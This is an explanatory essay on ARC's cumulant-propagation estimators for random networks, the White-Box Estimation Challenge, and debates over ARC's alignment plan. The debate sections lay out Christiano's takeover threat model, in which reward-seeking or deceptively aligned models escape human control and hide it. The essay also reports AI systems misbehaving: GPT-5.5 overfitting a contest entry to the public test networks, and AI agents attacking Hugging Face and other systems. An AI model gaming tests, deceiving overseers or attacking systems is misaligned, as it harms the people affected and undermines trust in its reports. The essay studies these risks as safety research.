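The algorithm is an improved form of the cumulant propagation that ARC introduced in 2022. The user chooses the highest order $K$ of cumulants to track. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which have mean 0 and variance 1, and computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. It then returns the means of the outputs.

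Passing through the weights is simple, because a cumulant of weighted sums is a weighted sum of cumulants. If $X$ stands for the values that enter a layer and $Z$ for the sums its neurons compute, then

$$\kappa(Z_i, Z_j) = \sum_{a,b} W_{ia}\, W_{jb}\, \kappa(X_a, X_b).$$

The rule for third-order cumulants has three weights in each term, and each higher order adds one more. This step is exact but takes a lot of computation. At width 256 there are nearly 17 million third-order cumulants, and updating them directly takes on the order of $n^4$ operations.

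The non-linear functions are harder. The program approximates each of them with a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials suited to inputs that follow a bell curve. For a standard bell curve, the expansion of ReLU begins

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.399 + 0.5\,z + 0.199\,(z^2 - 1) + \cdots$$

These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another, so stopping after any term gives the approximation of that degree with the lowest mean squared error. The first number is the average output, and the second measures how strongly the output rises with the input.

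The expansion also determines how related two neurons remain after the non-linear step. If their inputs follow a joint bell curve with means 0, variances 1 and covariance $c$, the covariance of their outputs is

$$0.25\,c + 0.080\,c^2 + \cdots$$

Two different neurons in a wide layer typically have a covariance of around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or one-sixteenth at width 256. The second term is then about 2 per cent of the first, so the program can leave it out. When the program tracks third- and higher-order cumulants, the formula has many more terms, one for each way of linking the input cumulants. Wu and colleagues organise these terms with diagrams like those used in statistical physics, and drop the terms that become negligible in wide networks.

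### A network with two hidden neurons

A very small network shows what each kind of cumulant contributes. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent inputs that follow the standard bell curve. The hidden values are

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2),$$

and the output is $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$.

Each hidden value has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so $h_1 - h_2$ has a mean of 0. If the two values were unrelated, the variance of their difference would be 0.682. The average of ReLU over a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.399\,\sigma$, so tracking only means and variances gives an estimate of

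$$0.399 \times \sqrt{0.682} = 0.329.$$

But both hidden values depend on $x_1$ and tend to rise together. Their covariance is 0.180, which lowers the variance of the difference to $0.682 - 2 \times 0.180 = 0.322$ and the estimate to 0.227.

The true mean is 0.178. The remaining error arises because $h_1 - h_2$ doesn't follow a bell curve. About 35 per cent of the time, both hidden values are zero, so their difference is too. The third-order cumulant doesn't reflect this because the difference is symmetrical around zero. Including the fourth-order cumulant, which does reflect it, lowers the estimate to about 0.206.

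With $K = 2$, ARC's algorithm would keep only the first term of the formula for the covariance. It would compute a covariance of 0.150 instead of 0.180, which would lead to an estimate of 0.246. Dropping the other terms causes a large error here because the two neurons have a covariance of 0.6 before the ReLU step, about ten times what is typical at width 256.

### Three refinements

That shortcut never works for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. In the example, $c$ would be 1, and the first term would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. A wider network would have the same error. The algorithm therefore takes separate averages of $\text{ReLU}(z)$ and its square, which are easy to calculate exactly for a bell curve, and uses

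$$\text{Var}[\text{ReLU}(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{ReLU}(z)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{ReLU}(z)\big]^2.$$

The same problem affects higher-order cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. Wu and colleagues handle these similarly, by expanding powers of the non-linear function as well as the function itself. They call the resulting quantities power cumulants.

The second refinement applies when $K$ is odd. Cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times are larger than others of the same order, so some cumulants of order $K+1$ are too large to ignore. When $K = 1$, for example, the program tracks means, but it can't calculate the mean of a ReLU neuron without an estimate of the variance. Tracking all the cumulants of order $K+1$ would take too long, so the program keeps only one extra number, the full trace, which is the sum of the cumulants of that order in which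 the neurons come in pairs. For $K = 1$ this is the sum of all the variances.

When the researchers removed these two changes, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling. With the changes in place, the squared error fell roughly in proportion to $1/n^K$ in wide networks, as the theory predicts. ARC says it found the changes only because it had reorganised its research around beating sampling.

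The third refinement saves time without changing the answer. A full table of $K$th-order cumulants has $n^K$ entries, but when $K$ is at least 3 the program can store it as a combination of smaller tables with about $n^{K-1}$ entries in total, and keep it in this factorised form from layer to layer. By the paper's operation counts, this reduces the arithmetic for $K = 3$ to about a fifth at width 256 with four hidden layers. The saving grows with width but shrinks with depth, because the number of operations in the factorised version rises with the square of the number of layers.

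### What the theorems guarantee

Sampling needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to reach a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$, and each run takes about $n^2$ operations. Wu and colleagues proved that their algorithms can reach the same error, on average over random networks, in the times shown here.

| Method | Time, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Basic algorithm | $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
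| Factorised algorithm | $n/\varepsilon^2$ |

Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a squared error of about $1/n^K$. The basic algorithm does this in about $n^{K+1}$ operations, while sampling takes $n^{K+2}$ for the same error. But $K$ has to be a whole number, so getting an error slightly below $1/n^K$ requires going up to the next order, which can make the basic algorithm take as many operations as sampling. The factorised version takes only about $n^K$ operations, so it stays ahead of sampling by a factor of $n$ even in that case.

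Both theorems hold for a fixed number of layers as the width $n$ grows, and for tolerances that shrink no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. The faster running time also requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be no larger than about $1/n^2$. At width 256, sampling would need roughly 65,000 samples or more to reach that accuracy.

The proofs cover only non-linear functions that are polynomials, so they exclude ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to general functions with more work, and their experiments suggest that ReLU networks behave as predicted.

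A more serious limitation is depth. The theorems treat the number of layers as a constant, so they don't show how wide a network with 30 layers would have to be before the algorithm wins. The researchers conjecture that the squared error, measured relative to the variance of a single run, is at most

$$c_K \left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. If so, doubling the depth could make the error 16 times larger when $K = 4$. Their measurements roughly fit this pattern. The error of sampling does not grow with depth in this way.

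### Accuracy at width 256

The researchers tested networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. They compared squared errors at equal numbers of arithmetic operations. The table shows the results for the factorised versions at width 256.

| Hidden layers | Result against random sampling |
|---|---|
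| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once $K$ reaches 4 |

The method is exact for networks with one hidden layer. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the test inputs evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of one to ten. Results for GELU and tanh, two other common non-linear functions, were similar to those for ReLU. In narrow networks, the method did poorly, and tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse.

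The operation counts make the current program look more efficient than it is. A table of cumulants contains many duplicates, since the covariance of neurons 3 and 7 is also that of 7 and 3. The program calculates the duplicates, but the researchers didn't count them because better software could avoid them. Measured by running time on a modern graphics processor, the method still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers, but in general it did much worse than by operation count and often lost to sampling. The program spent most of its time on a small share of the operations, which ran slowly in plain Python. Wu and colleagues expect that more programming work would bring running time much closer to the operation count. That is plausible, but until someone does it, the method's advantage in deeper networks is mostly theoretical.

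In 1999, Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton gave formulas for propagating the means and variances of distributions through networks, and later researchers added covariances. Wu and colleagues contributed a method for cumulants of any order and an analysis of its error.

### Rare events

To test the method on rare events, the researchers replaced the final ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used 205 random networks of width 256 and tracked cumulants up to third order.

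The algorithm uses about as many operations as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling with that many runs is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times lower, around one in 570,000. It was more accurate than all the alternatives tested until the probability approached one in 57 million. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

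One alternative used samples to estimate the mean and variance of each neuron's input to the final step, then fitted a bell curve. Another also estimated the third cumulant and did better. Propagating the cumulants through the network did better than both, so its advantage comes partly from including the third cumulant and partly from calculating it more accurately than sampling can.

The comparison left out importance sampling, which had beaten ARC's extrapolation methods on small language models in 2024. The test event, a neuron exceeding a threshold, was also much simpler than the failures ARC fears. It lies at the far end of a smooth distribution, whereas a model might misbehave only when several learned conditions hold at once.

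### Training without samples

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can adjust the weights to reduce a calculated loss instead of one measured on examples. ARC calls this mechanistic training. The calculated loss could include the probability of a disaster too rare to turn up in ordinary training. ARC expects models trained this way to generalise very differently, and hopes the method would prevent deceptive alignment.

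The first demonstration was small. The team used distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was a random network of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers. To calculate the loss, the program treated the two as a single network with shared inputs. If $A$ is one of the teacher's outputs and $B$ the student's version of it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A-B)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B).$$

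Cumulant propagation with $K = 2$ estimates everything on the right-hand side. The student learned over 256 training steps, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on batches of 36 samples.

Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the student's weights become less random as it learns. Second, a calculated loss can be wrong in the same direction at every step, so its errors can accumulate, while a sampled loss is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so its errors tend to cancel out.

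### Beyond random weights

The algorithm relies on all high-order cumulants being small, but training can make a few of them very important. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the estimator advice about which high-order cumulants to track, and updating that advice after every training step. This would be a case of the matching sampling principle, under which suitable advice always exists.

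The advice could be a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doubts this works exactly as stated, because a network might begin by applying a hard-to-reverse function to its own weights. The estimator might then need a compact description of that function's output instead of the weights.

The method is also hard to apply to real data, because it needs a formula for the distribution of inputs. Such a formula may exist for board games, formal mathematics or simulated physics, but photographs and text come only as examples. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues partly solved this by calculating means and covariances from images of handwritten digits and using them to train small classifiers, without feeding individual images through the network. Nobody has shown that low-order cumulants such as these are enough for data as complex as language.

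Even for random networks, Wu and colleagues don't know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or as the required accuracy increases while the width stays fixed. ARC launched a public contest on the problem of depth.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning contests. According to AIcrowd, contestants had to write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron in its last layer. They could use any method, including sampling. The contest limited the number of arithmetic operations, so faster hardware didn't help. In each of the main phases, the limit allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

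The contest grew harder after the warm-up round, which began on 28 May 2026.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | None |
| Phase 1, from 18 June | 256 | 32 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | $100,000 |

The Phase 2 prizes were $80,000 for the three best scores and $20,000 for the best algorithmic idea. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favored mechanistic ideas and gave less credit to ideas that relied heavily on sampling or carefully tuned constants.

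When ARC announced the contest, it strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling altogether. The warm-up seemed to support this, since its leading entries combined a version of ARC's third-order algorithm with small trained networks that corrected the estimates. But with 32 layers, sampling did better. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best Phase 1 methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant propagation a better chance.

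*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), written by a contestant, surveys the methods that entrants had published. One entrant found that the error of ARC's third-order algorithm grew about threefold, then eightfold, then twelvefold with successive doublings of depth, and that the algorithm was unstable at 32 layers. The same entrant explained that errors build up because a small mistake in the means passes through each layer almost unchanged, so the mistakes from all 32 layers add up. Another entrant found that multiplying the estimates from covariance propagation by 0.992 reduced their squared error about threefold, making them as accurate as the third-order method with one five-hundredth of the computation.

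### How the samplers won

The strongest published entries chose their inputs deliberately. In a ReLU network of this kind, doubling the input doubles the output. A program can therefore average over the input's length exactly and run the network only to average over directions. Several teams replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048 that cover the sphere very evenly. The set has 129 groups of 256 perpendicular axes, with each axis used in both directions.

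*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used such a design and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling on the public test networks. Another entrant, kaileh57, proved that choosing better directions would gain little more. For an idealised 32-layer network of infinite width, no fixed set of directions of that size with non-negative weights can reduce the relevant measure of error by more than about 0.02 per cent.

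Examining individual neurons also reduced the computation needed. Some neurons almost never fire and others fire on nearly every input, so their behaviour is easy to predict. A program can identify these neurons by quickly calculating means and variances, and use most of its computation on neurons whose behaviour is less certain.

One of the best documented entries, by a team called Puffi, combined the two approaches. It ran the network on the fixed directions, used a mechanistic estimate of the ninth layer to work out how far those runs were from the true average, and corrected the final answer accordingly. The correction reduced the error by 17.6 per cent, and the entry scored about seven times better than plain sampling.

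The same team built a purely mechanistic estimator that kept a compressed summary of the fourth-order cumulants. It had 77 per cent less error than ARC's third-order algorithm at 32 layers, and 48 per cent less than the fourth-order one while using about a two-hundredth of the computation. This suggests that choosing which information to keep matters more than tracking higher orders. The estimator's error was still about eight times that of sampling with the fixed directions.

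A few months of open competition produced much better sampling methods, but no published mechanistic method that could match them. These results don't rule out a mechanistic method that outperforms sampling at this depth, and ARC had already acknowledged that its own methods break down in deep networks.

Few of the highest-scoring entrants explained their methods, so the evidence is incomplete. According to one write-up, 864 graded submissions scored better than the one it described, and nearly all of them were undocumented. No published technique could explain the accuracy of two entries at the top of the public leaderboard, and a final rescoring at the end of Phase 1 removed them from the top.

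### AI systems as contestants

ARC encouraged contestants to use language models as much as they liked, and ran the contest partly to see how far that would get them. Some central problems in ARC's research had become a matter of improving a well-defined score, which language models were rapidly getting better at. ARC wasn't sure whether it would learn anything general from code written mostly by models. It asked contestants to disclose what models had written and to label any explanation they hadn't checked.

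Many warm-up entries appeared to have been made with models' help, though ARC didn't know how much. One contestant left almost all the research, ideas and experiments to models. At first, GPT-5.5 worked in a loop to improve the program. When the score suddenly improved a lot, the contestant asked another model to check the work, and it found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test networks. Later, Anthropic's Fable directed a group of GPT agents. The project also produced a list of 69 rejected ideas, with measurements for each, which the contestant thought might be more useful than the entry.

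Overfitting of this kind also worried other entrants. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to a submission that used the same number of operations on every private test network but varying numbers on the public ones. AIcrowd replied that it would rerun selected entries on newly generated networks and rank them only on those results, so the public leaderboard would not decide the prizes.

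### Results so far

An early Phase 2 entry suggests that mechanistic estimates became more useful once the networks were wider and shallower. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a program that takes 75 per cent of its answer from a form of covariance propagation and 25 per cent from sampling. On 100 public networks, the program had about 25 per cent less error than its baseline and used less than a tenth of the permitted operations. One early entry is weak evidence about which approach won.

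Phase 2 closed to submissions on 17 October 2026. AIcrowd was still rerunning the Phase 1 entries when it announced Phase 2, and a contestant wrote in a forum post that the winners would be announced on 15 November. No official list of winners for either phase appears to have been published by early December. AIcrowd had provisionally scheduled a workshop on the contest for 11 and 12 December at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

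## Why ARC bets on theory, and whether the bet can pay off

Good estimates for random networks are only one of five things the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs for its plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which ARC published in June 2026, Mike Winer gives a personal account of all five and the progress on each.

### The plan in 2026

While a powerful model trains, a second program detects structure forming in the weights and turns it into advice. A mechanistic estimator combines this advice with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimates how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Training then adjusts the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The catastrophe might be a coup, or the model might sabotage the training of its successor, which would then carry out the coup. Developers could train against the bad behaviour without having any examples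 of it.

| What the plan needs | Progress by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that match sampling on many kinds of computation | They work for wide random MLPs and some other random problems |
| A way to detect learned structure and turn it into advice | ARC fully understands no non-trivial case |
| A way to handle real inputs, such as ChatGPT's | Little work so far, but a list of definite technical questions |
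| A definition of the behaviour to aim for | Little recent work |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | ARC has mostly set it aside |

Winer thinks ARC could divide the work on estimators among academics. One might extend the MLP results to transformers, and another might work on idealised computers or a problem from condensed matter physics. ARC was still learning something important from each new case.

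He thinks defining good behaviour is the most neglected part of the plan. The plan needs a mathematically precise function, which may be slow to compute, that scores a model's outputs or the resulting state of the world. Winer favours an AI that keeps its user safe, helps her learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to her future self. But such an AI could also score well by influencing what she later believes, so training would have to reward it for improving the world, not her opinion of it. Few people know both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to work on this, and Winer doesn't expect to be able to test any solution for years.

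### Structure as compression

The plan requires the second item in the table, a way to turn learned structure into advice. Winer guesses that this advice should be some form of compression. The guess draws on two ways of measuring complexity.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million zeros, but the shortest program for a million random bits is almost certainly about a million bits long. Any unusual property of a network makes a shorter program possible. If only one network in 1,000 has the property, a program can identify such a network by its place in the list of networks that have it, which saves about ten bits.

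Complexity doesn't separate structure from noise, however. Random bits have nearly the highest complexity possible, yet "it's random" tells you everything important about them. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the structure. It splits the description of some data $x$ into two parts:

$$K(x) \approx (\text{bits needed to define a set } S) + \log_2 |S|,$$

where $x$ looks like a random member of $S$. Sophistication is roughly the first part. Suppose that a string has 1,000 bits and every second bit repeats the one before it. A short program can define the set of all such strings, and the other 500 bits are noise.

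For a trained network, $S$ would be a family of networks in which it is typical. An estimator that is accurate on average over the family should then be accurate for that network too. Finding the family is the hard part. Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so ARC considers versions with a limit on running time.

Winer suspects that this idea is connected to ARC's wish to watch training, since training is itself a process that produces the network, but he admits that his thoughts on this are half-baked. Until ARC fully understands one example, it can't tell whether compression is the right form for advice.

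### Christiano's case for a backup

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he came back to an unfinished plan. When developers see a model misbehave, they can build tests that penalise the behaviour and train the model on them. He fears that this will produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid penalties. For a capable enough model, escaping human control would be another way to cheat without being penalised. The model would also have a reason to keep people from noticing, because they would retrain it if they noticed.

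A model with an ambitious long-term goal could be worse, because it would do whatever looked aligned in tests so that developers would deploy it widely. If training happened to push a model towards such a goal, the model's scores would improve and further training would reinforce the change.

Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. His estimate of the overall risk of takeover is similar, but he says this is partly a coincidence. Takeover could happen even if existing methods are good enough, because developers might apply them badly. If the methods fail, people might still prevent takeover by finding others or agreeing not to build the systems.

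Most current research tries to shape how models generalise, to stop them from doing harm, or to detect misalignment. Christiano values all three approaches but thinks they could fail together. Very capable models may learn to game their training however developers arrange it. People may be unable to recognise a malicious action even when another AI points it out. Detecting misalignment would then help only if developers had a good response to it.

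In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, one reader replied that most alignment work doesn't fit these categories. He described it as adding training tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and thought it had little chance of working on much more capable systems. Christiano said he counted such work among existing methods, and that developers could push those methods much harder. He called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

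Slowing AI down could give people time to find something new, but he expects a delay of months or years, not decades. He thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. Immediate threats would take up most people's attention during that time, and the strategic and conceptual work AI systems do might still be "slop" that only looks good in the short term. He therefore wants people to do some of the thinking now.

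Christiano doesn't think ARC needs to wait and see how current methods fail. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argues that a model that makes such an attack for reward could become one that tries to take over the US government without any conceptually surprising change.

This is a good argument for preparing early, but only for work that AI systems won't soon do better. ARC has already misjudged this once, when it spent about a person-year on a formal conjecture before an internal OpenAI model refuted a closely related one. In response, Christiano wants to automate as much of ARC's technical work as possible and is hiring someone to lead that effort.

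### From 20 per cent to 19.6

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant. To succeed, ARC would need an automatic and efficient way to find explanations of trained models, including those trained on real-world data. It would also need to be able to use these explanations to answer questions it couldn't answer by sampling.

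He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6. He doesn't publish the calculation, but these figures imply how much a success would have to be worth. If the whole benefit came from the 10 per cent chance, and success removed a fraction $v$ of the risk, then

$$20\% \times 10\% \times v = 0.4\%,$$

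so $v$ is a fifth. Christiano believes that success would reduce the risk "by a lot". But part of that reduction wouldn't be due to the work ARC is doing now, because someone might have found the same methods later. He also includes some smaller benefits, so the fraction could be a little lower than a fifth.

The result is proportional to the chance of success, and people disagree most about that chance. Dávid Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, puts it at roughly zero. He recalls his colleagues usually saying 10 to 20 per cent. He admits his own figure may sound overconfident, but says that with so much at stake, even a small probability would have persuaded him to stay.

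Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that if ARC fails, it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because its technical bet is now specific enough to be proved wrong. That period ends around the middle of 2027, counting from his return in the summer of 2026. He says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

### Does everything have an explanation?

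The plan depends on two bets, and Christiano is confident about only one of them, which is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. For example, a simulation might show billiard balls gathering on one side of the table, or a search program expected to work 1 per cent of the time might work 99 per cent of the time. Christiano says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough for their calculations to agree with it.

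Neural networks are the obvious exception. Anyone can give GPT-5.6 random problems from a simple distribution and measure what fraction it solves, but nobody can calculate that fraction from its weights. Christiano thinks the only difference between such a model and other computations is that the model is far more complex.

Matolcsi finds the general principle dubious, though not absurd. ARC's researchers went through many famous theorems and conjectures and could almost always find a simple heuristic argument. The most worrying exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size divisible by four, there is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple reason for it. Matolcsi thought ARC therefore had to believe either that the conjecture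 was false or that everyone had missed the explanation.

One awkward case doesn't refute the principle. But mathematicians choose to study patterns that seem likely to yield results, while gradient descent keeps anything that lowers the loss. Mathematicians' success is therefore weaker evidence about networks than about mathematics.

### Does explaining cost much more than finding?

The other bet is that explaining an interesting phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Christiano gives this less than even odds. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex ones, so he hopes a well-designed search that also uses gradient descent could explain those.

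This history is stronger evidence that explanations exist than that they are easy to find. Counting was enough to notice Chebyshev's pattern in the remainders of primes, for example, but finding the heuristic reason for it took many decades. If explaining a large model took even ten times as much computation as training it, few companies would pay for the explanation.

ARC's attempts to explain learned networks, mostly by hand, aren't encouraging. The largest network it more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and Christiano says explaining all the networks in the AlgZoo collection would be "a huge milestone".

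One reader of Christiano's announcement reported solving ARC's challenge of estimating the accuracy of the 432-weight network. According to a summary by the AI model Fable, the reader's calculation gives 0.953019, which matches the sampled figure to all six decimal places. A calculation from the weights alone should differ slightly from a sampled figure, because sampling has random error. The exact match suggests that the method sorted the errors found by sampling into types rather than predicting them. The code is private, so others can't easily check.

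### What an unreadable explanation would be for

ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read its explanations. Christiano said that an explanation of a chess program should let us calculate how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. It wouldn't teach anyone the rules of chess. If the program played badly on purpose in certain situations, its estimated chance of winning would fall in those situations, but the estimate wouldn't show that the bad play was deliberate.

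He would look for a takeover attempt in the same way. Developers would estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and the estimate should jump when the model starts trying to take over. They could then train the model to lower that estimate.

Another reader asked why a model wouldn't learn to game this measure too. Christiano replied that ordinary training scores only what the model does in training, so a model can always match the desired behaviour there. A mechanistic estimate also covers how the same model would behave in other situations, so training could directly penalise bad behaviour in those situations.

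A more basic objection was that alignment isn't a property of a model's computation. Following an instruction literally may be helpful or negligent, depending on what the person wanted, what she had misunderstood and whom else it affects. Even a complete explanation of the weights wouldn't settle which of these facts matter. ARC lets developers choose which events to ask about, which works for events that an investigation would expose. Christiano concedes that this approach would miss a takeover hidden too well for an investigation to find. To catch one, ARC would have to judge the causes of what people observe, as it had hoped to do with mechanistic anomaly detection.

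### "Barack" and "Obama"

Matolcsi's main worry about finding explanations is that a model simply learned some facts from its data. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in American history, which isn't in the network, so anyone explaining the network has to accept the pairing as an empirical regularity.

But someone could also call it an empirical regularity that a model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to. Accepting that regularity without explanation would defeat the purpose, because deceptive alignment could be causing it.

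Many facts are somewhere in between. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. Gravity explains both, so a program that looks for the best explanation might try to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never knew. Finding it could take far more computation than training the model did.

ARC's plan at the time was to score explanations by how much of the important behaviour they covered. An explaining program would get a budget equal to some percentage of the training compute and explain the easiest and most important parts first. Matolcsi calls the problem of allocating this budget well "capacity allocation". If the program used its budget on explaining Newton, it might run out before it reached any deception. ARC considered starting from a catastrophe detector and explaining only the parts of the model that affected it,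 but had no method for tracing those parts.

Models can also depend on things outside themselves, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or a human assistant, and an explanation of a model's success has to include why these work. People usually explain such things by goals. For example, shops have food because competent staff have the job of stocking it. This kind of explanation would be useless for ARC's vault, because "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" is true whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the camera.

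Matolcsi compared ARC to a team building a bridge across the Atlantic. In his analogy, the researchers studying tiny networks were laying bricks in Liverpool, while those planning how to use the explanations were designing the road in New York. He still thought the work might produce a useful technique by accident.

Mark Xu replied that gradient descent faces the same problem and solves it without anyone deciding what matters. A language model has too few weights to memorise every falling object separately, so it learns something general about falling, but it memorises "Obama". Xu hoped that an explanation trained in parallel with the model would separate basic facts from general patterns in the same way. "Obama" would count as a basic fact because the model memorises it, but the model's decision to deceive would not.

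Matolcsi didn't think the comparison went far enough, because explaining a hidden scheme, unlike learning a general rule, doesn't improve predictions.

Hilton had hoped to put off the problem of learned facts, but he came to agree that no realistic use of heuristic arguments could avoid it. The only exception he and others could think of was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, which they didn't find especially compelling. He still thought it would be easier to develop the theory first, because that should make the problem more concrete, but he now considered it worthwhile to do some work on both in parallel.

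### Christiano's answer to Matolcsi

In 2026 Christiano returned to the discussion and said ARC now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system. It had previously been willing to accept some facts about chess, such as the value of a queen, as empirical regularities. That worried him, because "the model tells the truth" might then count as one too. He now thinks ARC should be able to calculate how much less likely a program is to win without its queen, more accurately than by playing a number of games. He counts only facts about an unknown source of data, such as human writing, as empirical regularities.

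He also thinks that ARC no longer needs to allocate capacity among explanations. It used to imagine one estimator $\mathbb{G}(X \mid \pi)$, whose explanation $\pi$ had to cover whatever mattered. It now imagines a series of estimators

$$\mathbb{G}_m(X \mid \pi),$$

where $m$ is the computing budget. For a network with a trillion weights, $\pi$ would have roughly a trillion numbers and would describe all the structure that the network has learned. The countless unimportant details wouldn't go into $\pi$. The estimator would work out more of them as $m$ increased. A very specific question might need some extra advice, about as long as the question itself.

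Some allocation is still necessary for facts about the world, such as that a calculator gives correct answers. ARC would learn these as a model does, by training on predictions, and would look for the simplest set of facts from which it could calculate the model's performance. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of a language model. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts shouldn't produce it as a starting point.

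Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond. Christiano's answer removes one of Matolcsi's main worries, because ARC can't excuse a failure on a chess program or a list-sorting network by calling the behaviour an empirical regularity. But Christiano acknowledges that this makes the agenda look more ambitious and moves much of the difficulty to its earlier steps. Nobody has yet tested whether facts about the data can be separated from a model's own reasoning, and he would leave that until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

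### Choosing the language too early

Hilton's 2024 overview of the agenda drew a long critique from a reader with a background in mathematics, who liked much of ARC's work but not its foundations. ARC's diagram of its plan had heuristic explanations at the root and every application based on them. The critic compared this to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules. A better theory of independence could be useful without being the right language for every network, just as cellular automata may be interesting without being the foundation of physics.

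The critic also wanted ARC to start from real networks. For example, an image model has to capture the irregular texture of a cat's fur, and ARC had no proposal for which parts of the model to treat as independent in that case. Physicists developed some of their most powerful mathematics by starting from the observed behaviour of materials such as magnets. The critic argued that they would have made much less progress if they had tried to analyse every conceivable magnet-like system. This complaint about worst-case theory is reasonable, because assumptions that hold for real networks and survive small changes could simplify the problem enormously.

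Hilton called it probably the best critique ARC had received since it began work on heuristic explanations. He ranked four versions of ARC's idea from broad to narrow. He was comfortable defending the broadest, which was to look for a mathematical account of networks rather than stories people can follow. He thought the narrowest was probably too specific and that ARC had spent too long on it.

They also disagreed about how to judge progress. Hilton had pointed out that interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. The critic thought this was too strict a test for a young science, since Darwin's theory counted as progress long before anyone used it to breed better crops. By 2026, two of the best-known interpretability teams had moved closer to Hilton's standard, but they did so by working on current models.

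### The pragmatic turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks. They would instead choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measure progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named as an influence Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

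Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand networks' mechanisms, which has proved difficult. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a model's written reasoning may reveal less. Anthropic also has incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems, and often needs to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

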